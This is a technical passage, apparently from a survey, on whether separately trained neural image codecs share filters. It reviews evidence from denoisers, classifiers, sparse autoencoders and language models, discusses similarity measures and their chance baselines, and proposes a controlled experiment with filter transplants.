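Outside compression, separately trained networks often compute nearly the same function, and their strongest features usually recur from one training run to the next. Weaker features recur less often, although groups of them can still span the same subspace across runs. How far these results carry over to codecs depends on whether a network has an internal code whose axes can rotate and whether large values in that code add to the training loss.

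### Denoisers trained on different photographs

Denoisers are the most similar to codecs, because they also learn to restore photographs with little squared error. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of denoisers on sets of face photographs that had no image in common. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, a bias-free convolutional UNet. The researchers first removed near-duplicates, then trained on sets of 1 to 100,000 images.

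A denoiser can turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little of the noise at a time over many steps. Both networks generated images this way, starting from the same noise. This is a demanding test of whether they match, because small differences between them can add up over the steps. When trained on up to 100 images, each network reproduced pictures from its own training set. With 1,000, it produced distorted versions of its training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set.

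The researchers published histograms of the cosine similarities between the paired faces, but no average. The similarities moved towards 1 as the training sets grew, though a few pairs still differed. In one example, the two networks followed the same path for about half the steps and then arrived at different faces. Networks also agreed when the researchers used a second convolutional architecture and when they trained on photographs of bedrooms, for which 20,000 images of 32×32 pixels were enough.

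This agreement is on the input-output function, and it is stronger evidence of shared filters in denoisers than it would be in codecs. Two denoisers that compute exactly the same function have the same Jacobian, and so the same filters, but two codecs can restore every image identically and still have different filters.

Codecs may need fewer photographs to agree, though. The UNet processed a whole 80×80 face at once, while each number in the factorized-prior codec depends on at most 61×61 pixels, so one large photograph provides many training examples. The statistics of very small areas converge quickly. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) compares the principal components of 5×5 patches from two separate sets of 30,000 small photographs. Every component had a scalar product above 0.975 with its counterpart, where 1 is a perfect match. Two codecs trained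 on different photographs would therefore start from almost the same KLT, at least for small patterns.

### Waves where waves are not the best choice

Kadkhodaie and colleagues then examined the networks' Jacobians. The Jacobian of a good denoiser is nearly symmetric, so the output can be written as

$$f(y) = \lambda_1 (e_1 \cdot y)\, e_1 + \lambda_2 (e_2 \cdot y)\, e_2 + \cdots$$

Here $y$ is the noisy image, the $e_k$ are perpendicular patterns, and $\lambda_k$ is the share of each pattern that the network keeps. For two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95 and added noise with a variance of 0.1, the best linear denoiser keeps $1.95/2.05 = 95\%$ of their scaled sum and $0.05/0.15 = 33\%$ of their difference. These patterns are the same as the KLT's, so a denoiser has preferred axes even though its loss has no bit-rate term.

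A trained denoiser adapts its patterns to each image. For faces, these patterns were waves that followed contours and filled smooth regions, and the network kept less of the finer waves.

To find out whether these waves came from the photographs or from the network, the researchers trained denoisers on images for which waves are not the best choice. One set contained 100,000 pictures of a disk that varied only in position, size and two brightness values. These pictures can change in only five ways, so at low noise an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and discard the rest. The network's first five patterns closely matched the ideal ones, but it also partly kept waves along the edge of the disk and in the background, which let extra noise through.

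In another test, they rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. An ideal denoiser could undo the rearrangement and would do as well as before, but the convolutional network did much worse.

The architecture therefore favours waves to some extent, whatever the training images contain. Most of the codecs discussed so far also consist of small convolutional filters with nonlinear steps between them, so their architecture could explain some of the similarity between their filters.

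### Separating the data from the architecture

Changing the architecture while keeping the same photographs, or the reverse, can show which of them causes the agreement. Few studies do this, partly because it is hard to make the comparison fair. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) uses only UNets for this reason.

*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a UNet with a transformer, whose attention layers can combine information from anywhere in the image. With 100,000 training images, both removed noise about equally well. But the transformer's Jacobian had sparse, irregular patterns instead of the waves, so a network can denoise photographs well without wave-like patterns. As the training set grew, the transformer did learn to concentrate its attention on nearby pixels,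 a local focus that convolutions have by design.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 photographs of faces. All four networks generated similar pictures from the same noise, so a shared architecture can't be the only reason for agreement. A linear denoiser calculated from just the mean and covariance of the photographs also produced similar pictures. When the researchers divided the photographs so that the two sets had different means or variances along one principal component, networks trained on the different sets agreed markedly less.

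The two studies are compatible because similar outputs don't require similar Jacobians. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. A convolutional codec and a transformer codec could likewise restore photographs almost identically and still have different local filters.

Covariance also explains only part of the agreement. The pictures closest to the linear prediction tended to be the most consistent between training sets, but the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. An experiment by Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) gives more direct evidence that covariance shapes the filters themselves. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), they made imperceptible changes to the pixel statistics of a training set, and the trained network's output then depended on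 different input pixels. The best linear denoiser had the same dependencies as the trained networks, which were local for natural images and long-range for aligned faces.

Wang and colleagues also worked out where two linear denoisers trained on different photographs should disagree. For a principal component of variance $v$, and with everything else equal, the disagreement is proportional to

$$\frac{v}{(v+\kappa)^2},$$

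where $\kappa$ is the noise variance, adjusted upwards for the limited number of photographs. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the expression is 0.46 for a variance of 1.95, 2.5 for a variance of 0.1, and 0.10 for a variance of 0.001. Disagreement is greatest when the variance equals $\kappa$. Both denoisers keep much stronger patterns and discard much weaker ones, so they have little to disagree about in either case.

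A codec similarly drops patterns whose variance is below the allowed squared error. If the analogy holds, codecs trained on different photographs should differ most in the weakest patterns they keep, and lambda determines which patterns those are.

### Classifiers: the same patterns, mixed differently

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) compared the weights of image classifiers from the VGG family. It treated each filter as a list of weights, nine for a 3×3 filter, and computed the principal components of all the filters in each layer. From the second layer on, these components looked nearly the same in every layer. They also looked similar across filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and across three sets of photographs. Networks trained on photographs with random labels had slightly distorted versions of the same components.

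Untrained filters have independent random weights and no preferred patterns, so training must have produced these components. They hardly depend on the labels, so they probably come from the photographs and the convolutional design. That makes them more likely to carry over to codecs than most findings about classifiers. But they describe only the small patterns inside each layer, which can be combined into many different encoder filters.

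Each layer mixes the channels of the layer before it, and the axes of those channels are arbitrary, so Guth and Ménard used Procrustes analysis to fit a rotation between two networks' activations before comparing how their weights vary. On their scale, 0 is the similarity after a random rotation and 1 is roughly the similarity of two samples from the same distribution. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights were very similar. Networks trained on different photographs were also similar in the early layers, but less so in deeper ones. Networks trained on true labels scored only about 0.2 against networks trained on random labels, even though both had seen the same photographs.

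The task therefore strongly affects how a network mixes its channels. For a codec, the task includes the entropy model, and changing it seemed to reorganise the wavelet codec that Meyer and colleagues retrained. So even strong agreement among classifiers is weak evidence about how codecs combine simple patterns into filters.

Weak components are also hard to compare because there are few filters to estimate them from. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* contrasts 27 million image patches with 1,920 filters, and concludes that only the most important components of the filters can be measured accurately. In its example, two weaker components were unstable, but the plane they spanned was relatively stable. Some apparent disagreement about weak features may therefore be measurement error.

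### One dictionary for several networks

Another way to compare networks is to describe their activations with a sparse autoencoder, an analysis tool that expresses activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally each direction represents one concept, such as "yellow" or "dog face".

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single dictionary on three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, which had learned from different tasks. Each training step works as follows:

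1. Choose one of the three models at random and take its activations for a batch of images.
2. Encode them as weights on 6,144 shared concepts, and set all but the largest weights to zero.
3. Reconstruct the activations of all three models from these weights, using a separate decoder for each model.
4. Add up the three errors, and update the encoder and decoder of the chosen model.

More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models. When one of the roughly 100 strongest concepts was active in one model, it was active in all three 50% to 80% of the time. The researchers measured strength as energy, the squared length of a concept's average contribution to the reconstruction. Energy correlated with the number of joint activations at 0.63, and at 0.89 among concepts with more than 1,000 joint activations. Some of this correlation comes from how the two are measured,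 because a concept that is active more often tends to have both a higher average weight and more chances to be jointly active.

Joint training also favours shared concepts, because a concept that helps reconstruct all three models' activations reduces three errors instead of one. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each model, only 38% of the shared concepts had a match in ViT's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. They counted any cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, and random directions produced none. The separate dictionaries may have missed concepts that the models share, or joint training may have favoured concepts that matter little to any one model.

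Two follow-ups are consistent with partial sharing. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the dictionary into a shared part and a private part for each model. Adding a fourth vision model made common structure harder to capture, and the private parts accounted for more of the variation. *SharedSAE* (2026) applies the idea to language models and claims only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models tested. Similarly, training one set of filters jointly on two codecs could show that the set can describe both, but not that either codec had learned it alone.

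### When the dictionary changes but the network does not

Two feature dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the dictionary's random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared. Because the network was the same, all of the difference came from the dictionary method. A 30% overlap between dictionaries for two separately trained networks would therefore not show that the networks had learned different features.

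The strongest features are usually much more stable than the rest. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with five seeds on models that connect images with text. They paired the concepts one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.16 for all 4,096 concepts but 0.92 for the 512 most used, which account for 99% of the total weight. The other concepts must average about 0.05. Inside a single codec, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues found a similar link between importance and consistency across images.

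Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either almost all of them or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces, so much of the difference between runs was in which axes they used within those subspaces, as in the tie between straight and diagonal filters.

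These experiments resemble a comparison of codecs, because the dictionaries learn from a fixed set of activations, the codecs learn from a fixed set of photographs, and only the seed changes between runs. Someone interpreting a language model can treat variation between dictionaries as a fault of the method, but variation between codecs would be a real difference in the codecs themselves. Codecs probably have less freedom to vary, because their code contains fewer numbers than the image, while these dictionaries contain many more features than each activation vector has numbers.

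### When the strongest features disagree

The most important features are sometimes the least reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened a language model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

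The cause is a single direction that contains most of the variance of the activations. Suppose an activation is $(10, 0)$. A dictionary can represent it with the feature $(1,0)$ at a weight of 10, or with the two features $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ at weights of 6.25 each. Infinitely many other combinations work. These dictionaries could use 64 features at a time, and their loss did not depend on the size of the weights, so training did not favor any one combination. Removing one feature of the pair leaves an error of 3.75 in the second coordinate, which helps explain why such features seem important.

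A penalty on the size of the weights removes this freedom, because the single feature has a total weight of 10 and the pair has 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. They also compared dictionaries that limit only the number of active features with a standard type that penalises total weight:

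| Language model | Variance in the strongest direction | Top 50 shared, number limited | Top 50 shared, weight penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

There is a similar distinction in the theory of linear codecs between limiting how many numbers a code contains and counting its bits. Under a Laplace distribution, the bit count acts much like this penalty. Photographs also have one dominant pattern, their average brightness. An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction error could therefore divide up brightness differently in each run, but a codec should not.

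### Language models that differ by a rotation

The experiments on dictionary seeds don't show whether separately trained language models differ. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models, each trained on a different language, by their internal codes for translated sentences. The closest code in the other model belonged to the right translation only 0.2% of the time without any map, but 88.7% of the time after a single fitted rotation. An affine map had a lower squared error than the rotation (0.44 against 0.69) but found the right translation less often. The models therefore arrange sentences in much the same way, although picking one sentence out of a test set requires less precision than restoring a photograph.

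Two networks' dictionaries can match well even when their activations differ by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examines dictionaries for separately trained transformers, from a two-layer model to Pythia-70m. Their decoder directions matched closely, but an encoder trained on one network failed on the other until a fitted rotation aligned the activations. The rotations looked like uniformly random draws, so training seems to have given these networks no preferred axes, unlike training a codec with a factorized entropy model.

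### One family of solutions, different members

In the small networks of Chughtai and colleagues, much depended on the random seed even though every run learned the same kind of solution. The main task was to combine two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. The networks used representations, which assign each reordering a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. Six basic representations were available, besides a trivial one.

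Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned two of the representations, usually the "sign" representation, a single number that is 1 or −1, and the "standard" one, which uses 4×4 matrices. Three others appeared less often, and one never appeared. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

A feature's energy was a poor predictor of whether it recurred. In the network analysed in detail, the standard representation made up 93% of the input weights and the sign representation 7%. Removing the standard representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing the sign representation raised it to only 0.0009. Yet networks learned the sign representation consistently and early, and the standard one often but less reliably. Whether a feature recurred seems to have depended more on how easy it was to learn than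 on how important it was.

In photographs, the features that are easier to learn are more likely to be the ones with more energy. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that diffusion models typically learn directions with larger variance faster, and in photographs those are the coarse patterns. When fine filters are tied, the choice between them is more like the group task, where several solutions work and chance helps select one. Many pairs of those 50 networks would have learned the same two representations, so two codecs could also agree on such filters by chance.

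## What evidence would establish that codecs share operations?

The best evidence would be filters that match one to one across separate training runs, and match more closely than filters from networks never trained on photographs. The filters should also still work when moved from one codec into another. No single similarity score shows all of this. Each of the common scores can be high for codecs with different filters, or low for codecs that perform the same operations.

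### Matches that arise by chance

Suppose we take one filter from codec A and look for the most similar of the 192 filters in codec B. We measure similarity by the absolute correlation between pixel weights, because the sign of a channel is arbitrary. The best of the 192 candidates will look somewhat similar to the filter from A even if the two codecs have nothing in common.

How similar depends on how many independent ways the filters can vary. If they vary freely in $p$ dimensions, the correlation $r$ between two unrelated filters has a density proportional to $(1-r^2)^{(p-3)/2}$. The best of 192 candidates exceeds a level $t$ half of the time when

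$$P(|r| > t) = 1 - 0.5^{1/192} \approx 0.0036.$$

Solving for $t$ gives the typical best match between unrelated filters:

| Dimensions in which the filters vary | Typical best match among 192 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.40 |
| 768 | 0.10 |

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies the largest correlations that arise by chance among random vectors, and uses the term "maximum spurious correlation". A filter for a 16×16 colour patch has 768 weights, so the chance level would be 0.10 if the weights varied independently. The leading filters of a codec are smooth, which raises the chance level. If they were all blends of the 20 coarsest waves, a match of 0.6 could arise by chance and would not be evidence of a shared operation.

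The chance level rises further as we search over more alignments. If we also let each filter shift by up to 8 pixels in any direction, each candidate has 289 possible positions, and the chance level in 20 dimensions could rise to about 0.8.

Correlating the outputs of two filters instead of their weights can make different operations look alike. If one filter reads only the left pixel of a pair and another reads only the right one, their weights have nothing in common, but their outputs on photographs have a correlation of 0.95 because neighbouring pixels do.

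One-to-one matching removes some of the inflation because it stops one filter from matching several others. Suppose filter A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Picking the best match for each A filter gives an average of 0.85 but uses B1 twice. The best one-to-one pairing averages 0.80. With 192 unrelated filters on each side, one-to-one matching lowers the average only slightly below the values in the table, so a null baseline is still necessary.

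*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) offers a good baseline. It compares five language models trained from different seeds. For each neuron, it finds the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then repeats the search after randomly rotating that other model's layer. The rotation keeps all the information but destroys the individual axes. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had a correlation more than 0.5 above the rotated baseline. Subtracting the same kind of baseline for codecs would directly test whether two codecs share axes or only a subspace.

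### Similarity scores with a baseline above zero

Many researchers summarise the similarity of two networks in one number. The usual choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought into wide use for this purpose. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' codes, with one row per image and one column per code number, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

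$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The score is 1 if one code is a rotated copy of the other. A codec that stores the sum and difference of two pixels therefore gets a perfect score against one that stores the raw pixels.

CKA also gives most of its weight to the strongest patterns. If two codecs both stored the average of the four-pixel block from earlier but unrelated numbers for everything else, their CKA would still be 0.999.

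Unrelated codes don't score zero either. For two independent codes, each made of $d$ uncorrelated numbers with equal variance and measured on $n$ images, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 192 numbers and 434 images, the number of images Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used for their correlations, that is 0.31. With 10,000 images it falls to 0.02.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured this baseline by repeatedly shuffling one network's codes, so that the two networks' rows no longer referred to the same images, and recomputing the score each time. They then rescaled the real score so that the level exceeded by 5% of the shuffled scores became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. If that level were 0.32, a raw score of 0.40 would become $(0.40-0.32)/(1-0.32) = 0.12$. When a study reports the best score over many pairs of layers, it has to take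 the best score from each shuffle too, since the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to a well-known claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Over 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours two models share. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

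A match between two codecs' codes that survives a shuffling test is weak evidence that the codecs use the same filters. Two codecs that restore photographs well will each give similar codes to similar photographs, whatever filters they use. The shuffling test also checks only whether the two codes are related at all. Two untrained encoders would pass it, since both respond to the brightness of the same photographs.

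### Different filters with the same spectrum

Comparing filters by their spectra, as Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues did, ignores position and sign. It can therefore confuse an edge filter with a bar filter, such as these two on a row of eight pixels:

$$(1,1,1,1,-1,-1,-1,-1) \quad\text{and}\quad (-1,-1,1,1,1,1,-1,-1).$$

Two filters can have zero correlation but identical magnitude spectra if one is a shifted copy of the other, with the row wrapping around. Smooth filters are especially likely to have similar spectra because they all have strong low frequencies and weak high ones.

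To check whether this mattered in their study, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the ranking with the cosine similarity of the pixel weights and found similar trends in all three networks. This supports their ranking of channels within one network, where each channel keeps its place, but it doesn't show whether spectra can separate the filters of two networks, where the channels have no common order.

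Networks can have closely matching spectral profiles without having the same filters. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly the first-layer filters of image classifiers respond, as a group, to each principal component of small image patches. These profiles had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between networks trained from different seeds and 0.80 to 0.92 between two architectures. Their correlations with the profiles before training were close to zero, so the agreement came from training. But rotating the set of filters leaves the profile unchanged, so filters that compute the scaled sum and difference of two pixels have the same profile as filters that copy each pixel.

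The profile also depended little on the task, since networks trained on random labels had nearly the same one, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. For a simple linear network, Chowers and Weiss derived a formula for the profile that depends only on the covariance of the patches and the training schedule. The formula fitted real classifiers very well. A correlation of 0.99 between seeds can therefore arise simply because both networks trained on photographs.

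### Maps that create agreement

Stitching can also succeed between networks that learned different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one classifier to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They connected the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network through a small trained layer. The stitched network sorted the colours into ten classes with 100% accuracy, slightly higher than the digit network's 99.0% on digits.

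Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random vectors. They generated these in 1,000 clusters, one for each class of an ImageNet classifier, and stitched them into the classifier. Accuracy was 97% to 100% in the later layers, compared with 76% for the classifier on real photographs, but below 5% in the two earliest positions. The researchers think stitching works in such cases because the classes form separate clusters, so the added layer only has to map each cluster to the right output.

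They also stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits, and got pictures that looked like digits. This is less worrying for codecs than it sounds, because the stitch only had to turn each piece of clothing into some digit, and the researchers judged the results by eye. Restoring the original photograph to within a few decibels requires far more information than clustering alone can provide.

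The map's training objective also matters. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, asked which layer of a classifier is most similar to a given layer of the same classifier. The answer should always be the layer itself. When they trained the map to maximise the final accuracy, they got that answer only 64% of the time for a convolutional network and 24% for a transformer. When they fitted the map to reproduce the target layer's own values, they got it every time. They traced the failures to maps that produce values that don't normally occur in the receiving network. For codecs, we should therefore fit the map to the second codec's code, not to the restored image. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests stitching from an untrained network to check how much the map learns by itself.

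Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, replied to Smith and colleagues with a stricter form of stitching. They adjust random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly like a real image. Then they train the map on these artificial images, with the second network's response to them as the target. If the second network responds to an image as noise where the first responds to it as a cat, the map can't learn anything useful. In ordinary stitching, a network that had learned to classify by the colour of a single pixel looked compatible with a normal one at deep layers. In the stricter version, their agreement fell to chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only classifiers, and they point out that there is no true measure of similarity to check the method against.

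Codecs discard information by design, and two codecs may discard different information. A codec that stores only the sum of two pixels gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ the same code, but one that stores only the left pixel gives them different codes. Searching for images that get the same code from one codec, then encoding them with the other, would show whether the two discard the same information.

### Agreement that strict measures miss

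One-to-one matching can also miss an operation that two codecs share. Suppose codec A averages four pixels in one channel, with the filter $(1,1,1,1)/2$, while codec B uses four channels that each read one pixel. B can compute the same average by adding its channels, but no single filter in B has a correlation above 0.5 with A's. In general, if a codec divides an operation equally among $k$ perpendicular filters, the best match has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$. For four channels this is 0.5, which is below the chance level of 0.61 in the table, so one-to-one matching would not detect the shared operation.

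Li and colleagues met this problem in classifiers and added two looser kinds of matching. The first predicts each unit from a few units of the other network, and the second matches groups of units instead of single units. Groups don't always match either. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compared the subspaces that sets of neurons span in networks with different starting weights, and found them less similar than people had expected.

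Agreement is hardest to detect when networks represent more features than they have units. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed that if two networks contain the same features but mix them independently, their CKA is about $m/(m+n)$ for $m$ units and $n$ features. With 192 channels and 1,920 features, two such networks would score only 0.09. In their simulations, pairs that shared only some features could even score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the pairs that shared all of them compressed the features more. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports a similar effect in small trained networks. Almost no neuron correlated above 0.5 with a neuron in a network trained from another seed, but agreement rose in the 16- and 32-neuron networks after sparse autoencoders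 had separated the features.

The rate term discourages mixing, so this effect should be weaker in codecs. But a low one-to-one score still has to be checked with looser measures before anyone can conclude that two codecs have nothing in common.

### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal, not a published protocol. It first trains one codec with ten random seeds, then changes one thing at a time and trains each variant with five seeds.

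| What changes | Variants |
|---|---|
| Only the seed (ten runs) | Bias-free factorized-prior codec, lambda 0.8, video frames |
| Architecture | Wider filters; transformer layers |
| Entropy model | One that predicts each number from its decoded neighbours |
| Lambda | 0.05; 2.0 |
| Training images | A separate set of photographs; screenshots of text |

That makes 45 training runs. Ten seeds give 45 pairs to compare, but the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them. The error bars should come from resampling runs, not pairs.

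The comparison itself takes five steps:

1. Choose 1,000 photographs that no codec trained on, and divide them into two halves. Crop each to 128×128 pixels, so that a number in the middle of the code has its full surroundings.
2. At each photograph, compute the encoder filter and the decoder basis function of every channel for that middle position.
3. For every pair of channels in two codecs, correlate the encoder filters that belong to the same photograph, and average over the first half.
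4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, allowing sign changes but no mixing. Keep only the channels that each codec needs for its normal PSNR, since the others may vary at random.
5. Fix the pairs and signs, and score them on the second half. Then score the basis functions of the same pairs, without searching again.

The second half of the photographs guards against pairs that matched because of a few unusual images. But unrelated filters that happen to be alike will be just as alike on new photographs. Only comparison networks can show how often that happens, and the experiment needs several kinds.

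Untrained codecs of the same design show how much similarity comes from the architecture alone. A random rotation of one codec's filters shows how much comes from the filters spanning the same subspace. The DCT and a KLT fitted to the training photographs show how much similarity is possible without a neural network.

The most informative comparison is with codecs trained on scrambled photographs, made by adding random phases to each photograph's Fourier transform. Like the noise that Olshausen and Field used, these images have no edges but keep the covariance of the photographs, and therefore their KLT, apart from the effect of clipping some pixel values. Adding the same random phases to red, green and blue also preserves the correlations between colours. If codecs trained on this noise match the ordinary codecs as well as the ordinary ones match each other, edges played no part in the agreement.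 A linear codec with the same filter sizes, trained on the same noise, would serve as an overlapping counterpart of the KLT.

Subspace comparisons also need a chance baseline. One such comparison measures the share of one codec's filters that lies within the span of the other's. With $k$ random filters in $p$ dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is $k/p$. For the 17 channels in use at lambda 0.05 and 20 effective dimensions, that is 85%.

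### Moving filters between codecs

Small differences between matched filters may still affect the codec's performance. To find out, we can put one codec's filters into the other and measure the loss in PSNR at equal bpp.

Similar evidence exists for classifiers. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) studied networks that filter each channel separately before mixing the channels. They searched for a small set of 7×7 filters that could stand in for all the others, then replaced every filter with the closest one from the set, after adjusting its scale and adding a constant. In the largest network, replacing 49,632 filters with eight reduced accuracy only from 86.3% to 82.8%, without retraining. With eight random filters, accuracy was 0.09%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The original eight also worked in a second architecture,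 though accuracy fell further, from 82.3% to 76.0%.

The random patterns make this a convincing control. But the researchers left the layers that mix the channels unchanged, so the result applies only to the small patterns inside a network. The encoder filters computed from a codec's Jacobian include all of that mixing.

In a bias-free design, putting codec A's filters into codec B means giving B's decoder the numbers that A's encoder computes, in B's order and with B's signs. We should also allow one scale factor per channel, since scale is easy to adjust and has little to do with a filter's pattern. The bit count has to include any extra bits that B's entropy model needs to encode numbers it wasn't trained on. To compare at equal bpp, we can make the rounding coarser until the files are the same size.

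This is a very strict test. Suppose each new filter has a correlation of $r$ with the one it replaces, and the part that differs picks up an unrelated pattern of equal strength. The error is then $2(1-r)$ times the variance of the code number. For a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 50, and a codec with perpendicular basis functions, this alone limits the PSNR:

| Correlation between old and new filters | Highest possible PSNR |
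|---|---|
| 0.95 | 24 dB |
| 0.99 | 31 dB |
| 0.999 | 41 dB |

Transplanting filters that match at 0.95 would ruin the picture, even though they would look the same in a figure. The useful comparison is therefore between this loss and the loss for filters from the scrambled-photograph codecs, the KLT and an untrained network. Replacing one channel at a time would also show which filters are interchangeable, even if the whole set is not.

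Retraining the rest of codec B after the transplant can hide almost any difference between the codecs. Chowers and Weiss froze random filters in the first layer of deep classifiers, and the later layers learned to compensate with almost no loss in performance. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues moved filters between classifiers, froze them and retrained everything else. When they shuffled the filters at random across layers, accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 86.2%.

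Extra training can also cause an improvement that seems to come from the transplant. The accuracy of one classifier of cat and dog breeds rose from 36.3% to 52.4% when it was given its own filters back and the rest of it was trained again. Any codec test that includes retraining therefore needs a control in which a codec receives its own filters and the rest of it is retrained.

A better way to relax the test is to keep both codecs unchanged and allow more flexible maps between A's encoder and B's decoder. After maps that only reorder the channels and change their signs and scales, we could try a linear mixture of the channels at each position, and then a small nonlinear network. Each step lets the map correct another kind of difference, so the step at which the loss disappears shows how the codes differ.

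### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | One-to-one matches | Moving filters into the other codec | Deciding comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared filters | Well above all baselines | Small loss with reordering, signs and scales | A random rotation of one codec's filters destroys the matches |
| Shared subspace only | No better than after a random rotation | Large loss with reordering, small loss with a linear map | The subspaces overlap more than those of untrained codecs |
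| Shared information only | Near chance | Large loss with a linear map, small loss with a nonlinear one | Neither codec can tell apart the images that the other can't |
| Agreement due to architecture | High within one design, lower between designs | Small loss only within one design | The matches survive a change from photographs to text or noise |
| Agreement due to image statistics | High across designs, low for untrained codecs | Smaller loss than with filters from codecs trained on text | The matches weaken when the training images change |

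The first three rows describe what the codecs share, and the last two describe why, so one row from each group can be true at the same time. The answer may also differ between channels. Theory predicts shared filters for coarse brightness and only a shared subspace for some of the finer patterns. A single average over all channels would hide this difference, so a study should report results for each channel, in order of importance.

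Some effects of the architecture appear only through training, so untrained codecs can't reveal them. For example, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on pictures of disks, and the denoisers learned waves that weren't needed for those pictures. To account for such preferences, the experiment also changes the images.

The codecs trained on scrambled photographs would then show whether agreement due to image statistics comes only from pixel covariance or also from edges and other structure.

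### Sharing beyond the KLT

Two codecs that both learn the Karhunen–Loève transform (KLT) will match almost perfectly, but that match shows only that they trained on similar images, not that they share an operation beyond the KLT.

To look for something new, we can ask whether two matched filters resemble each other more than their common resemblance to the KLT would predict. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between the two filters, and let $r_{AK}$ and $r_{BK}$ be their correlations with the closest KLT pattern. After removing that pattern from both, the correlation is

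$$\frac{r_{AB} - r_{AK}\,r_{BK}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AK}^2)(1-r_{BK}^2)}}.$$

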